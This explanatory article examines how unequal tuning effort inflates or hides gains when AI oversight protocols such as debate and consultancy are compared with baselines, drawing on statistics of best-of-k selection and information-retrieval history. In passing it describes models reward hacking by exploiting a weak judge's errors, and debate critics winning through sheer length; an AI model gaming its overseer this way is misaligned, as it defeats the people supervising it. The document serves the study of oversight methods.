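# Unequal tuning effort between AI oversight protocols and their baselines

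## What is compared when an oversight protocol is said to help?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisor cannot do, or cannot check, without help. An oversight protocol is a procedure for making that supervision more accurate, such as having two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of a person. Researchers test a protocol by comparing it with a simpler method, the baseline, and report the difference as the protocol's gain. Each method's performance depends partly on its tuning effort, meaning the settings its designers tried, the prompts they rewrote, the failures they debugged and the time they spent on it. If the protocol received more tuning than the baseline, part of the reported gain comes from the extra tuning. If the baseline received more, the comparison understates what the protocol can do.

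Researchers are interested in oversight because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. This works only as far as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, where a rater who does not understand the science cannot give feedback that makes the report more correct. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the person with an AI judge, and it has the same weakness whenever the judge is less capable than the model it rates. The model may then learn reward hacking, gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

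Researchers can't score an experiment on questions that nobody can answer, so they pair a weak judge with a stronger model and use questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. There are several ways to make the judge weak. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid information. They asked about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) that the arguing models could read and the judge could not, so even two copies of the same model could play expert and non-expert. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where both saw the same question but the judge was a less capable model than the expert. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*,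 gave the stronger model a calculator and withheld it from the judge. All of these setups imitate a person overseeing a superhuman system, but a protocol that helps a judge who lacks information may not help one who lacks skill.

### One question under five procedures

Take a mathematics problem with two candidate answers, 36 and 40, of which 36 is right.

In direct question answering, the judge sees the problem and two options and picks one. This takes one call to the weak model and none to the stronger model, so the result shows what the judge could already do without help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues for measuring a judge's belief before the debate begins, because accuracy afterwards may reflect what the judge already knew.

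In random consultancy, the stronger model acts as a "consultant", and a coin flip decides whether it must argue for 36 or for 40. The judge sees the problem, the options and the consultant's argument, can question the consultant over several rounds, and then gives a verdict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure as a baseline for debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran it twice on every question, once for each answer, so exactly half the consultants argued for the wrong answer. They meant it to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

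Under open consultancy the stronger model, called the consultant, argues for the answer it would choose itself. A model that is good at mathematics will usually choose 36, and a judge who simply believes it will usually be right. A judge who always believed Kenton and colleagues' (2024) consultant would have been right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the questions without a hidden text and 71% of those with images. This is close to everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The name covers two different procedures. Roger (2024), who proposed the method in *Open consultancy*, takes the side the consultant picks as the final answer and uses the judge only to train the consultant. Kenton and colleagues took the judge's verdict as the final answer. They ran no new consultations, but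 reused the random-consultancy transcripts in which the consultant happened to be arguing for the answer it gave when asked directly.

Adding a single critique changes the judge's task slightly. The stronger model writes a full solution that ends in an answer, say 40. The same model, called again with a different prompt, then describes the solution's flaws. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether 40 is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its basic form of debate and calls the two roles Alice and Bob. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may also agree with the solution.

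To measure what the critique itself contributes, an experiment needs an arm in which the judge sees the solution with no argument attached. Elasky and Nakasako included that condition among the seven formats of an earlier experiment. It differs from direct question answering because the judge gets help from reading a strong model's solution, even without an argument.

In judged debate, one copy of the stronger model argues for 36 and another for 40. The debate usually runs for three rounds in these experiments, which gives six arguments, and the judge reads them all before deciding. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. A consultant arguing for 40 can skip the step where the calculation fails, but a debater doing the same faces an opponent who has an incentive to point it out. Some versions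 let one or both debaters choose a position, and some let the author of a solution answer a critic.

Multi-agent debate has little in common with judged debate besides the name. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise them, without a separate judge. The final answer is often chosen by majority vote. The purpose is to get a better answer from the group, so the natural baseline is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common. The baseline for judged debate is how well a weak judge does without the debate. Evidence for either kind of debate transfers poorly to the other.

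### What a researcher can adjust

A configuration is one complete choice of settings and prompts for a method. The table lists the main choices for three of the procedures above.

| Choice | Direct question answering | Open consultancy | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prompt, worked examples, written reasoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of the answer options | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompts for the stronger model | none | one role | two roles, possibly different in each round |
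| Number of rounds | none | yes | yes |
| Who speaks when | none | consultant or judge first | both debaters at once, or in turn |
| Word limits | none | consultant | each debater |
| Candidate arguments sampled, and how to select one | none | yes | yes, for each debater |
| Questions from the judge | none | yes | yes |

Debate has more settings to tune than direct question answering. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested six changes to their debate set-up: one round or three, one candidate argument or the best of four, no worked examples for the judge or six, written reasoning by the judge or none, simultaneous or sequential turns, and one order of the answers or both. Combining them all would give 2⁶ = 64 configurations of debate. Only the examples, the written reasoning and the answer order apply to direct question answering, which gives 2³ = 8. They varied the settings one at a time and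 found that most made little difference, so a long list of settings shows how much room there was for tuning but does not prove that tuning produced a gain.

Khan and colleagues made many such adjustments. They told debaters to open with a statement in the first round, criticise in the second and rebut in the third, after finding that debaters otherwise tended to repeat themselves. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, according to how many candidates they drew. They also rewrote the judge's prompt after finding that the judge accepted invented quotations as readily as verified ones. Before the main test with human judges, they spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments. They tuned the consultancy baseline too, including with a new prompt and best-of-16 selection (generating sixteen arguments and keeping the most persuasive). Direct question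 answering had far less to tune.

Training adds more settings. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debate arm had two main versions of the critic's prompt, a limit on critiques of 50, 100 or 150 words, and an optional round of rebuttal, none of which the single-model baseline had. Both arms had a learning rate, the size of each training update, and the team cut it to a quarter for debate to keep training stable with two players. Some of this tuning was unavoidable, because a contest between two players has to be balanced before it is useful, whereas a single model writing solutions has no opponent. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length.

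The choice of metric can also favour one arm, even when both arms are scored the same way. If a proposer solves 90 of 100 problems and the judge endorses every solution, the judge is 90% accurate but has caught no errors. Elasky and colleagues instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of solutions deserving a label that receive it). The judge that endorses everything scores about 0.95 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which averages to about 0.47. Consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, so accuracy will make consultancy look better than it is when the proposer is usually right.

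### Effort, computation and information

An oversight protocol and its baseline can differ in tuning effort, in the computation each uses when it runs, and in the information that reaches the judge. Reports of a gain often don't separate these differences. Rewriting a critic's prompt forty times is tuning effort, and the final run still uses about the same amount of computation. Asking the judge for eight votes instead of one uses more computation but gives the judge no new information. Giving the judge an article it lacked adds information and requires hardly any tuning.

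New methods tend to get more tuning than their baselines because they have more parts and their designers want to know whether they can work. But other people may have already tuned the baseline. Kenton and colleagues (2024) suspect that the ordinary finetuning of their judge models favoured direct question answering, because developers select finetuning methods on benchmarks in that format and users mostly ask questions and expect answers. Few models have had comparable training in judging debates. If their suspicion is right, using an off-the-shelf judge puts debate at a disadvantage that would not appear in any list of the experiment's settings.

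Debate usually uses more computation than its baseline. In Kenton and colleagues' main 2024 runs, three rounds with two debaters and four candidates per turn required 24 generated arguments, six selections and a verdict, while the judge alone gave a single answer. The judge did more work in consultancy, though, where it questioned the consultant between rounds, than in debate, where it only read the transcript. In training, the baseline can have the advantage. The 2026 debate runs used only about half of each batch to train the model to write solutions, so after the same number of steps the debate-trained solver had received less training on its main task. One remedy is to fix the amount of a stated resource. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* gives every protocol the same selection budget. This equalises that one resource but does not change how much effort went into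 tuning each protocol.

Information is the hardest of these to equalise. When the story is hidden, a debate judge reads quotations from it and a judge working alone reads none, so debate could win simply by giving the judge some of the text. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. They argue that it arises well beyond hidden texts, since there is no obvious way to adjust for how much "information" or "intelligence" each protocol delivers. Khan and colleagues controlled the quantity of text. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so either transcript could have at most 900 words over three rounds. The evidence still differs, because 900 words from one advocate don't contain the same things as 450 from each of two opponents. Some researchers instead give the judge the full article and no debate, which favours the judge working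 alone. That judge has more information than any debate transcript contains, so this condition is better read as a ceiling than as a baseline.

### Accurate verdicts and accurate models

Saying that a protocol "helps" can mean that it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate or that it makes a model trained on those verdicts more accurate. Most debate experiments have measured the accuracy of the verdicts, which takes fewer resources, as a proxy for the accuracy of the trained model.

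The proxy can fail badly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are mostly truthful on such questions, the judge would score very well, and there would be no oversight at all. What matters for training, they argue, is how much better a model does by telling the truth than by lying. They measure this as the agent score difference,

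ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the correct answer after hearing a model argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing a model argue for that. The two need not add up to one, since they belong to separate conversations. A judge who believes honest arguments with probability 0.8 and dishonest ones with probability 0.6 gives a difference of about 0.29 (in natural logarithms). Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

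Training also changes which outputs the judge sees. The model learns to produce whatever earns reward, so a rare error by the judge becomes common once the model finds it. Elasky and colleagues observe that endorsing a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Two protocols with equally accurate judges could therefore train quite different models.

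Best-of-N selection falls between prompting and full training. Researchers generate N candidate answers, keep the one the judge scores highest, and check whether it is correct. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) use it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning because they think choosing among ten candidates already applies enough pressure to expose some of the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself, then used held-out problems to measure the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and the share of the model's final answers that were right.

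## How can unequal tuning create or inflate a gain?

Suppose two oversight protocols work equally well. A team tries twenty configurations of the first and keeps the one that scores highest, then runs the second once with its default settings. If all 21 scores come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the first protocol will look better with probability 20/21, or about 95%. In general, under the same assumption, a method with *a* tries outscores an equally good method with *b* tries with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

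### The best of several tries

The size of the false gain depends on how much the scores vary. Assume that each configuration's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The probability that all *k* scores fall below *m* + *s*·*x* is Φ(*x*)^*k*, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single standard normal draw falls below *x*. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest score, and averaging over that density gives

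expected best of *k* = *m* + *s*·*c*(*k*), with *c*(*k*) = *k* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the standard normal density. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the same integral for every rank, not only the highest. A single try is average, so *c*(1) = 0. A University of Washington table lists *c*(5) = 1.16 and *c*(10) = 1.54. For larger numbers there is a formula by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*: *c*(*k*) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln *k* + 0.942)⁴. It gives 1.87 for twenty tries and 2.50 for a hundred.

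If *s* is 3 percentage points, the best of twenty configurations scores on average 3 × 1.87 = 5.6 points more than a single try. If the tuned protocol is truly 4 points better than its baseline, the measured gain will average about 9.6 points. If the team tries twenty configurations of the baseline and only one of the protocol, the same protocol will appear about 1.6 points worse on average.

The first few tries matter most. Going from one try to five adds 3.5 points, the next fifteen tries add 2.1, and the eighty after that add 1.9. A baseline that gets even five tries therefore loses much less than one that gets a single try.

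If *s* = 3, searching all 64 of Kenton and colleagues' (2024) debate configurations and all 8 for direct question answering would give debate an advantage of about 2.8 points. Most of those settings mattered little, so the true *s* was probably well below 3 and the advantage proportionally smaller.

### Real improvement and selection noise

A configuration can score well because it is better, or because the test questions happened to suit it. Its score is *m* + *t* + *e*, where *t* is its true advantage over the average configuration and *e* is measurement error. If *t* and *e* are independent and have standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.8 points, the standard deviation of the scores is *s* = √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3, as before. A 500-question test has a measurement error of about 1.8 points at 80% accuracy, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018.

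For normal variables, a configuration that scores *d* points above the mean is truly better by 2.4²/3² × *d* = 0.64*d* on average. The winner of twenty scores 5.6 points above the mean, so about 3.6 points are real improvement and the other 2.0 are selection noise, which is luck that disappears on fresh data.

Using a fresh test set, which is standard practice in machine learning, removes only the 2.0 points. The 3.6 points remain, and anyone who uses the tuned protocol will benefit from them. But the other protocol would also have gained 3.6 points from twenty tries, so they aren't evidence that the first protocol is better. To remove them from the comparison, the team has to tune the other protocol too.

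| Tries for each of two equally good methods | Expected gap, scored on the questions used for choosing | Expected gap, scored on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 20 and 5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the configurations' scores are independent, but successive edits of one prompt tend to score alike. If every pair of configurations has correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 5.6 points to about 4.0. Testing every configuration on the same questions similarly reduces the noise's contribution to the gain, because an easy set raises every score without changing which configuration wins. The figures also assume random draws, and a researcher who reads the failures and fixes them may gain much more from twenty tries.

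Unlike accuracy, the normal distribution also has no upper limit. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) reports that, near the best settings, scores from random search follow a "noisy quadratic" distribution, in which average performance has a ceiling and each training run's random seed adds normal noise. Once a search gets close to that ceiling, further tries can add little real improvement, but each is another chance to get a high score through noise. Luck therefore accounts for a larger share of the winning score as the search gets longer.

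Finally, one method may be more sensitive to its settings than the other. With twenty tries each, a method with a spread of *s* = 3 gains 5.6 points from tuning, and a method with *s* = 1 gains 1.9. When both methods get the same number of tries, their gains from tuning cancel out only if their spreads are also equal.

### The winner's curse in prompt tuning

The "winner's curse" is the tendency of the top scorer in any selection to have been lucky. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured it for language models whose prompts had been tuned on a benchmark. They began by simulating two systems on a 500-question test, with every configuration having the same true accuracy of about 60%. The second system always had three configurations. The first system came out ahead in 48.3% of trials when it also had three, and in 94.0% when it had fifty. These results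 are close to the 50% and 94.3% predicted by the formula *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of configurations for the first and second systems. Selection noise inflated the first system's reported score by 1.5 points with three configurations and by 4.0 with fifty.

Ordinary error bars do not solve this. In a related simulation, when there were fifty candidates, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the winning score contained the true value in only 49.3% of trials because the interval, though wide enough, was centred too high.

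For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned eleven open-weight models with two methods, random search and DSPy (a system that writes and selects prompts automatically), at four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. This gave 176 cases (2 subjects × 11 models × 2 methods × 4 budgets). In each case, they tuned on 100 questions to produce a shortlist of ten prompts from random search or six from DSPy. They then scored the shortlist on more than a thousand other questions and checked whether the tuned system beat the untuned default.

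The usual method is to score every prompt on all the questions and report the highest score. A correction called SIREN instead splits the questions in half ten times. In each split, it uses one half to weight every shortlisted prompt and the other half to score them, so no question is used for both. It then averages the ten results and computes a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choice of prompt and the scores.

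Measured against a common reference, the usual report had the wrong sign for "tuned minus default" in 67 of the 176 cases (38%), while SIREN had the wrong sign in 9. The table also shows how far the reported scores exceeded the reference, first for the usual report and then for a variant that picks the best prompt on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over repeated splits.

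| Subject and tuner | Right sign, usual report | Right sign, SIREN | Excess, usual report (points) | Excess, best prompt on held-out half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Law, random search | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Law, DSPy | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 1.01 | 0.08 |

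The 38% overstates the problem, because the common reference uses SIREN's weighting, which is nearly flat. Two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40%, for example, get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, whereas a team would normally use its best prompt. In mathematics with random search, scores on the held-out half, which contain no selection noise, still exceeded the reference by 2.25 points, so most of the apparent error of 3.06 points was real improvement from choosing a good prompt. Almost none of the apparent error in law with DSPy came from such improvement.

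In one of the "wrong" cases, DSPy used 1.5 million tokens to tune prompts for the model Yi-1.5 on mathematics. The default prompt scored 19.6%, the usually reported score was 21.4%, and the reference score was 19.3%. Choosing and scoring prompts on separate halves gave 21.1%, so the best tuned prompt probably did beat the default.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues judge each way of reporting by the performance of the prompts it would select. The usual report and SIREN then both give the right sign in 165 of 176 cases. This check probably undercounts wrong signs. It draws its "fresh" questions from the same pool and values each prompt by its score on that pool, so it can't detect a prompt that the whole pool happened to favour. For a team that uses its best prompt, the true number of wrong signs is probably between 11 and 67.

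SIREN corrects only for selection noise. It starts after the search ends, so if one system found better prompts through a longer search, that advantage stays in the result.

### Expected validation performance

To see how far a result depends on the length of the search, a researcher can plot performance against the number of tries. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed doing this with the runs a team has already made. The vertical axis shows expected validation performance, the average score of the best configuration after *n* random tries, measured on the data used for choosing. If *V* is the score of one random configuration, the formula is

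E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* · [P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(*V* < *v*)^*n*],

where the sum runs over the observed scores *v*. The bracket is the probability that the best of *n* tries scores exactly *v*. The probabilities on the right come from the team's own runs, so nobody has to assume a normal distribution.

Suppose three runs scored 60, 70 and 80. For *n* = 1, the formula gives the mean, 70. For *n* = 2, the bracketed terms are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives 74.4. A method that works with little tuning has a curve that starts high and stays flat, while a method that needs a lot of tuning has a curve that keeps climbing. Because the scores are validation scores, the climb includes both real improvement and selection noise.

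Two such curves can cross. If one method has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 3, then under the normal model the first leads by 3 points after one try, the two are level after nine or ten, and the second leads by 0.7 after twenty. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a convolutional neural network at sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy until each method had been given about ten tries, after which the neural network led. The best scores after fifty tries were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

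Whether the budget is measured in runs or time also matters. In that experiment, one logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and one neural network run took 39 seconds on a graphics card. Equal time would have given logistic regression about 25 times as many tries as the neural network. Dodge and colleagues also compared three ways of representing words for a sentiment classifier, with the budget measured in time. One did best below two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third at around ten days.

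Researchers can also use the curve to estimate how much tuning went into a published number. Dodge and colleagues retuned four models from the paper that introduced the SciTail dataset and a new model for it. Random search needed about two tries to match the published score of the simplest baseline and about twenty to match that of the new model. With a large budget, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the best model depended on the budget. They concluded that the baselines had received too little tuning. The original paper did not describe how its settings were chosen, so the twenty tries show how hard the new model's score is to reproduce with random search. The original team may have found its settings another way.

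The estimate has a flaw at the right-hand end of the curve. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that it is too low on average, because the formula allows the same run to count twice. They recommend averaging over distinct runs instead. In the example above, the three possible pairs of different runs have maxima of 70, 80 and 80, which average 76.7 rather than 74.4. In one simulation with 25 runs per method, the original formula ranked the worse of two neural networks higher for budgets of 20 to 25 tries. They also found that 95% error bars from the usual resampling method contained the true value only about 70% of the time at 20 tries. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once, so a reader can tell whether there were enough runs to separate two methods.

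### The choice of search space

The argument so far takes the range of configurations as given, but researchers choose that range, and their choice can decide the result. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. Cooper and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment that trained an image-recognition network with several optimisers, trying a range of learning rates for each. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simple optimiser, beat a more elaborate one called Adam. But Adam has another setting, ε, which the experiment had left at its default. When Cooper and colleagues varied ε as well, the difference disappeared.

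The reason is that Adam divides each update by the sum of ε and a quantity that changes during training. If ε is very large, this sum is nearly constant and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum. The wider search therefore included a near copy of the rival method. The same can happen in oversight experiments, since a debate judge prompted to ignore the debaters is answering the question alone. After enough tuning, a method that contains its baseline as a special case should never do much worse than that baseline.

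Cooper and colleagues turned the example into a formal definition. Let *p* be the statement "method J performs better than method K". Imagine an adversary who can choose any permitted search space and random seed, run searches and throw away results, all within an expected time *t*. Write ◇ₜB*p* if the adversary can reliably lead an observer to conclude *p* in that time. A way of comparing methods is "*t*-non-deceptive" if

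¬(◇ₜB*p* ∧ ◇ₜB¬*p*),

meaning that the adversary can't obtain both *p* and its denial. The comparison of SGD and Adam fails this test, because one search space led to "SGD is better" and another to "SGD is not better". The adversary represents the worst case of choices that honest researchers make out of habit.

A safe rule that follows from the definition is to conclude *p* only if the results support it and no search within time *t* could have supported its denial. This rule can't lead to both *p* and its denial. It is rarely practical, because nobody can check every search. Cooper and colleagues therefore offer a version for random search that divides the trials into groups and accepts only conclusions that every group supports.

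They prove that this version works if the permitted search distributions are not too different from one another. But a search that fixes ε and one that varies it are infinitely far apart on their measure, so the theorem does not cover the change that caused the problem in their own example. They had to use a preliminary search to find a sensible range for ε. They then ran 200 trials per optimiser and took repeated votes on random subsets of the trials, which is a looser rule than requiring unanimity. "SGD is not better than Adam" won 79% of the votes, enough for a threshold of 75% but not for one of 80%.

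Significance tests can't show whether a gain came from unequal tuning either. Repeating a run with new random seeds measures variation within one search space, but gives no information about spaces that nobody searched. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the first result looked statistically reliable.

### Effort that no trial count records

Papers rarely report the number of tuning tries, and even a complete count would leave out much of the work. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty papers with experiments from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% gave the ranges searched.

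The simplest omission is failing to report abandoned variants. Suppose a team builds four versions of a protocol, tries five configurations of each, and publishes only the best version with its five configurations. Readers will think the winner is the best of five, when it is the best of twenty. With *s* = 3, the expected best of twenty is about 2.1 points higher than the expected best of five.

Debugging works differently, because it raises the mean *m* for every configuration. If a program cuts off the judge's answer before the verdict, no search over other settings will recover the lost accuracy. Teams are more likely to notice such faults in the method they are building, because they read more of its output. Kenton and colleagues (2026) noticed that their critics were winning through length and added a word limit. A similar fault could easily go unnoticed in a baseline that a team ran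 only once.

Rewriting a prompt can combine both kinds of effort. Khan and colleagues' remedy for invented quotations would add just one configuration to a count of trials, but they arrived at it by studying transcripts and diagnosing a specific failure. Random draws from a list of prompts might never have fixed that failure.

Defaults inherited from earlier work can favour either arm. Dodge and colleagues point out that there may be no way to measure how much other people's experience has contributed to a popular baseline's settings. But those people may have refined the settings for another task, as with the default for ε. The starting point can also matter more than the work done afterwards. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports graphics-card code that runs 10.6 times faster than a naive starting version but only 2.03 times faster than a competent one.

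Giving every method the same number of tries does not remove these differences. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) applied one standard tuning procedure to models that make predictions from linked database tables. GraphSAGE, whose published results were relatively poor, improved moderately. RelGNN fell by nearly 450 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, a gap of that size means the higher-rated side wins about 93% of pairings. The paper attributes most of the fall to tuning, because the standard budget may have been too small to explore RelGNN's very large range of configurations as thoroughly as its developers had. It also allows for errors in its own reimplementations. RelGNN's published score may therefore partly reflect better tuning than other models received, while its score under the standard procedure may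 understate what it can do.

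## What happened in information retrieval when baselines were tuned?

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, has unusually good records of how stronger baselines affect reported gains. Its researchers share test collections, each containing documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. A team that tunes an old method can therefore compare the method's score with every score published on the same collection. Many collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation to which research groups submit ranked results, called runs.

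In ad hoc retrieval, a system ranks a fixed set of documents for a new query. The usual score is average precision (AP). For each relevant document, the scorer calculates what share of the documents up to and including that one are relevant, or records zero if the system missed it. AP is the average of these values. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, its AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The mean over all queries is the system's mean average precision, which many papers also call AP.

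The standard keyword method is BM25. In the form that *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives, a document's score is a sum over the words *t* of the query:

Σ IDF(*t*) · *f* / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b*·*L*)),

where IDF(*t*) is larger for rarer words, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. The setting *k*₁ controls how much repetition counts. In a document of average length, ten occurrences count 1.8 times as much as one if *k*₁ = 1, and 5.5 times as much if *k*₁ = 10. The setting *b* controls the correction for length, from none at 0 to full at 1.

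RM3 is a query expansion method. It runs a first search, treats the top documents as relevant, adds some of their words to the query and searches again. Its settings are the number of top documents used, the number of words added and the weight of the original query.

### A decade of gains without a trend

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered results on TREC collections from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008). Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that ad hoc retrieval had improved overall.

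*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, gives more detail on the survey of 108 papers. Only three reported an ad hoc score above the best automatic run originally submitted to TREC for the same collection, although later researchers had the benefit of hindsight. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection using BM25 with query expansion. That beat all but four of the results published since its release.

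The gains failed to accumulate because researchers chose their own baselines. Suppose one paper raises a score from 0.20 to 0.22 with a new way of weighting words, and the next starts from 0.20 again and reaches 0.22 by matching phrases. Both report a gain, but the second has not improved on the best score. A significance test can't reveal this, because it only compares the new method with the baseline in that paper. Armstrong and Zobel's team found that a paper's final score depended more on its baseline than on its year of publication. The 108 papers also used 83 different variants of the test collections, which made it hard for readers to notice the lack of progress.

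To check whether TREC submissions had improved, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five public search systems, in seventeen configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005. Neither the median nor the top submissions had improved overall relative to these systems.

The conclusion that retrieval had stopped improving was probably too strong, though. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) points out that the survey's charts mixed results from short queries with results from much longer ones, and that the TREC record on a chart often came from a system that had used the long version. Among results from short queries only, published methods had beaten the TREC record more than once, and on some collections most of them had. Even so, many papers had used weak baselines.

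### Does a gain survive on a stronger baseline?

Two improvements are additive if each still helps when the other is in place. They may not be additive if they use the same information. For example, a synonym dictionary and query expansion can both find documents that use different words from the query, so a system that has one may gain little from the other. If improvements were always additive, a weak baseline would do no harm, because the same gain would appear on a strong one.

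Armstrong and Moffat's team tested additivity by switching classic techniques on and off in one search engine. Kharazmi and colleagues report that the gains were additive on average but not in every case. In their own tests of newer techniques, they found much less additivity. These techniques diversify search results by reordering them to cover several aspects of a query, and the team applied them to 71 runs from TREC's web track. Three techniques that used TREC's own lists of subtopics significantly improved 89–95% of the 19 weakest runs but at most 30% of the 10 strongest. When the subtopics came from a public web directory instead, one technique significantly improved 21% of the weak runs and made 80% of the strong ones significantly worse. An ideal reordering would have improved both weak and strong runs, so the strong runs still had room for improvement.

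A new method may fail to show additive gains because it was tuned too little. Kharazmi's team had tuned most of the techniques, but a later study of diversification by Akcay and colleagues found additive gains after better parameter tuning, as Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*.

### Neural ranking models on Robust04

In the 2010s, deep learning brought many new models for scoring how well a document matches a query. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, doubted that these models beat older methods unless they were trained on click records from large search companies. As evidence, he took two recent papers, which he did not name, and tuned conventional methods on Robust04, a collection that both papers had used. It has about 250 queries and half a million documents, mostly news articles.

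Lin tried 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and up to 27,500 for RM3. He used the same cross-validation splits as each paper, choosing settings on some queries and scoring them on others, so selection noise did not inflate his baselines' scores.

| Mean average precision on Robust04 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's best conventional baseline | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| The paper's best neural model | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
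| Lin's tuned BM25 | 0.2526 | 0.2528 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 (two ways of tuning) | 0.2954, 0.2973 | 0.2991, 0.2956 |

With tuned baselines, the gain in Paper 1 almost disappeared, and the neural model in Paper 2 performed clearly worse than the baseline. Lin acknowledged that Paper 2 focused on another collection and achieved its aim of improving existing neural models.

The choice of method mattered more here than the tuning of its settings, so a thoroughly tuned baseline could still be weak. Paper 1 had tuned its keyword method well, since Lin's tuned version scored almost the same. He got a better baseline by building RM3, a query expansion method, on BM25 instead. In Paper 2, tuning raised plain BM25 from 0.238 to 0.253, but adding query expansion, which the paper had not tried, raised it to about 0.30. Even with default settings, BM25 with RM3 scores 0.2903 in a later version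 of Lin's software.

Lin suspected that researchers tune their baselines less rigorously because a better baseline only makes their contribution look smaller. He attributed this to confirmation bias, not dishonesty. He also saw a collective problem, since a team that holds itself to a higher standard will publish less than its competitors.

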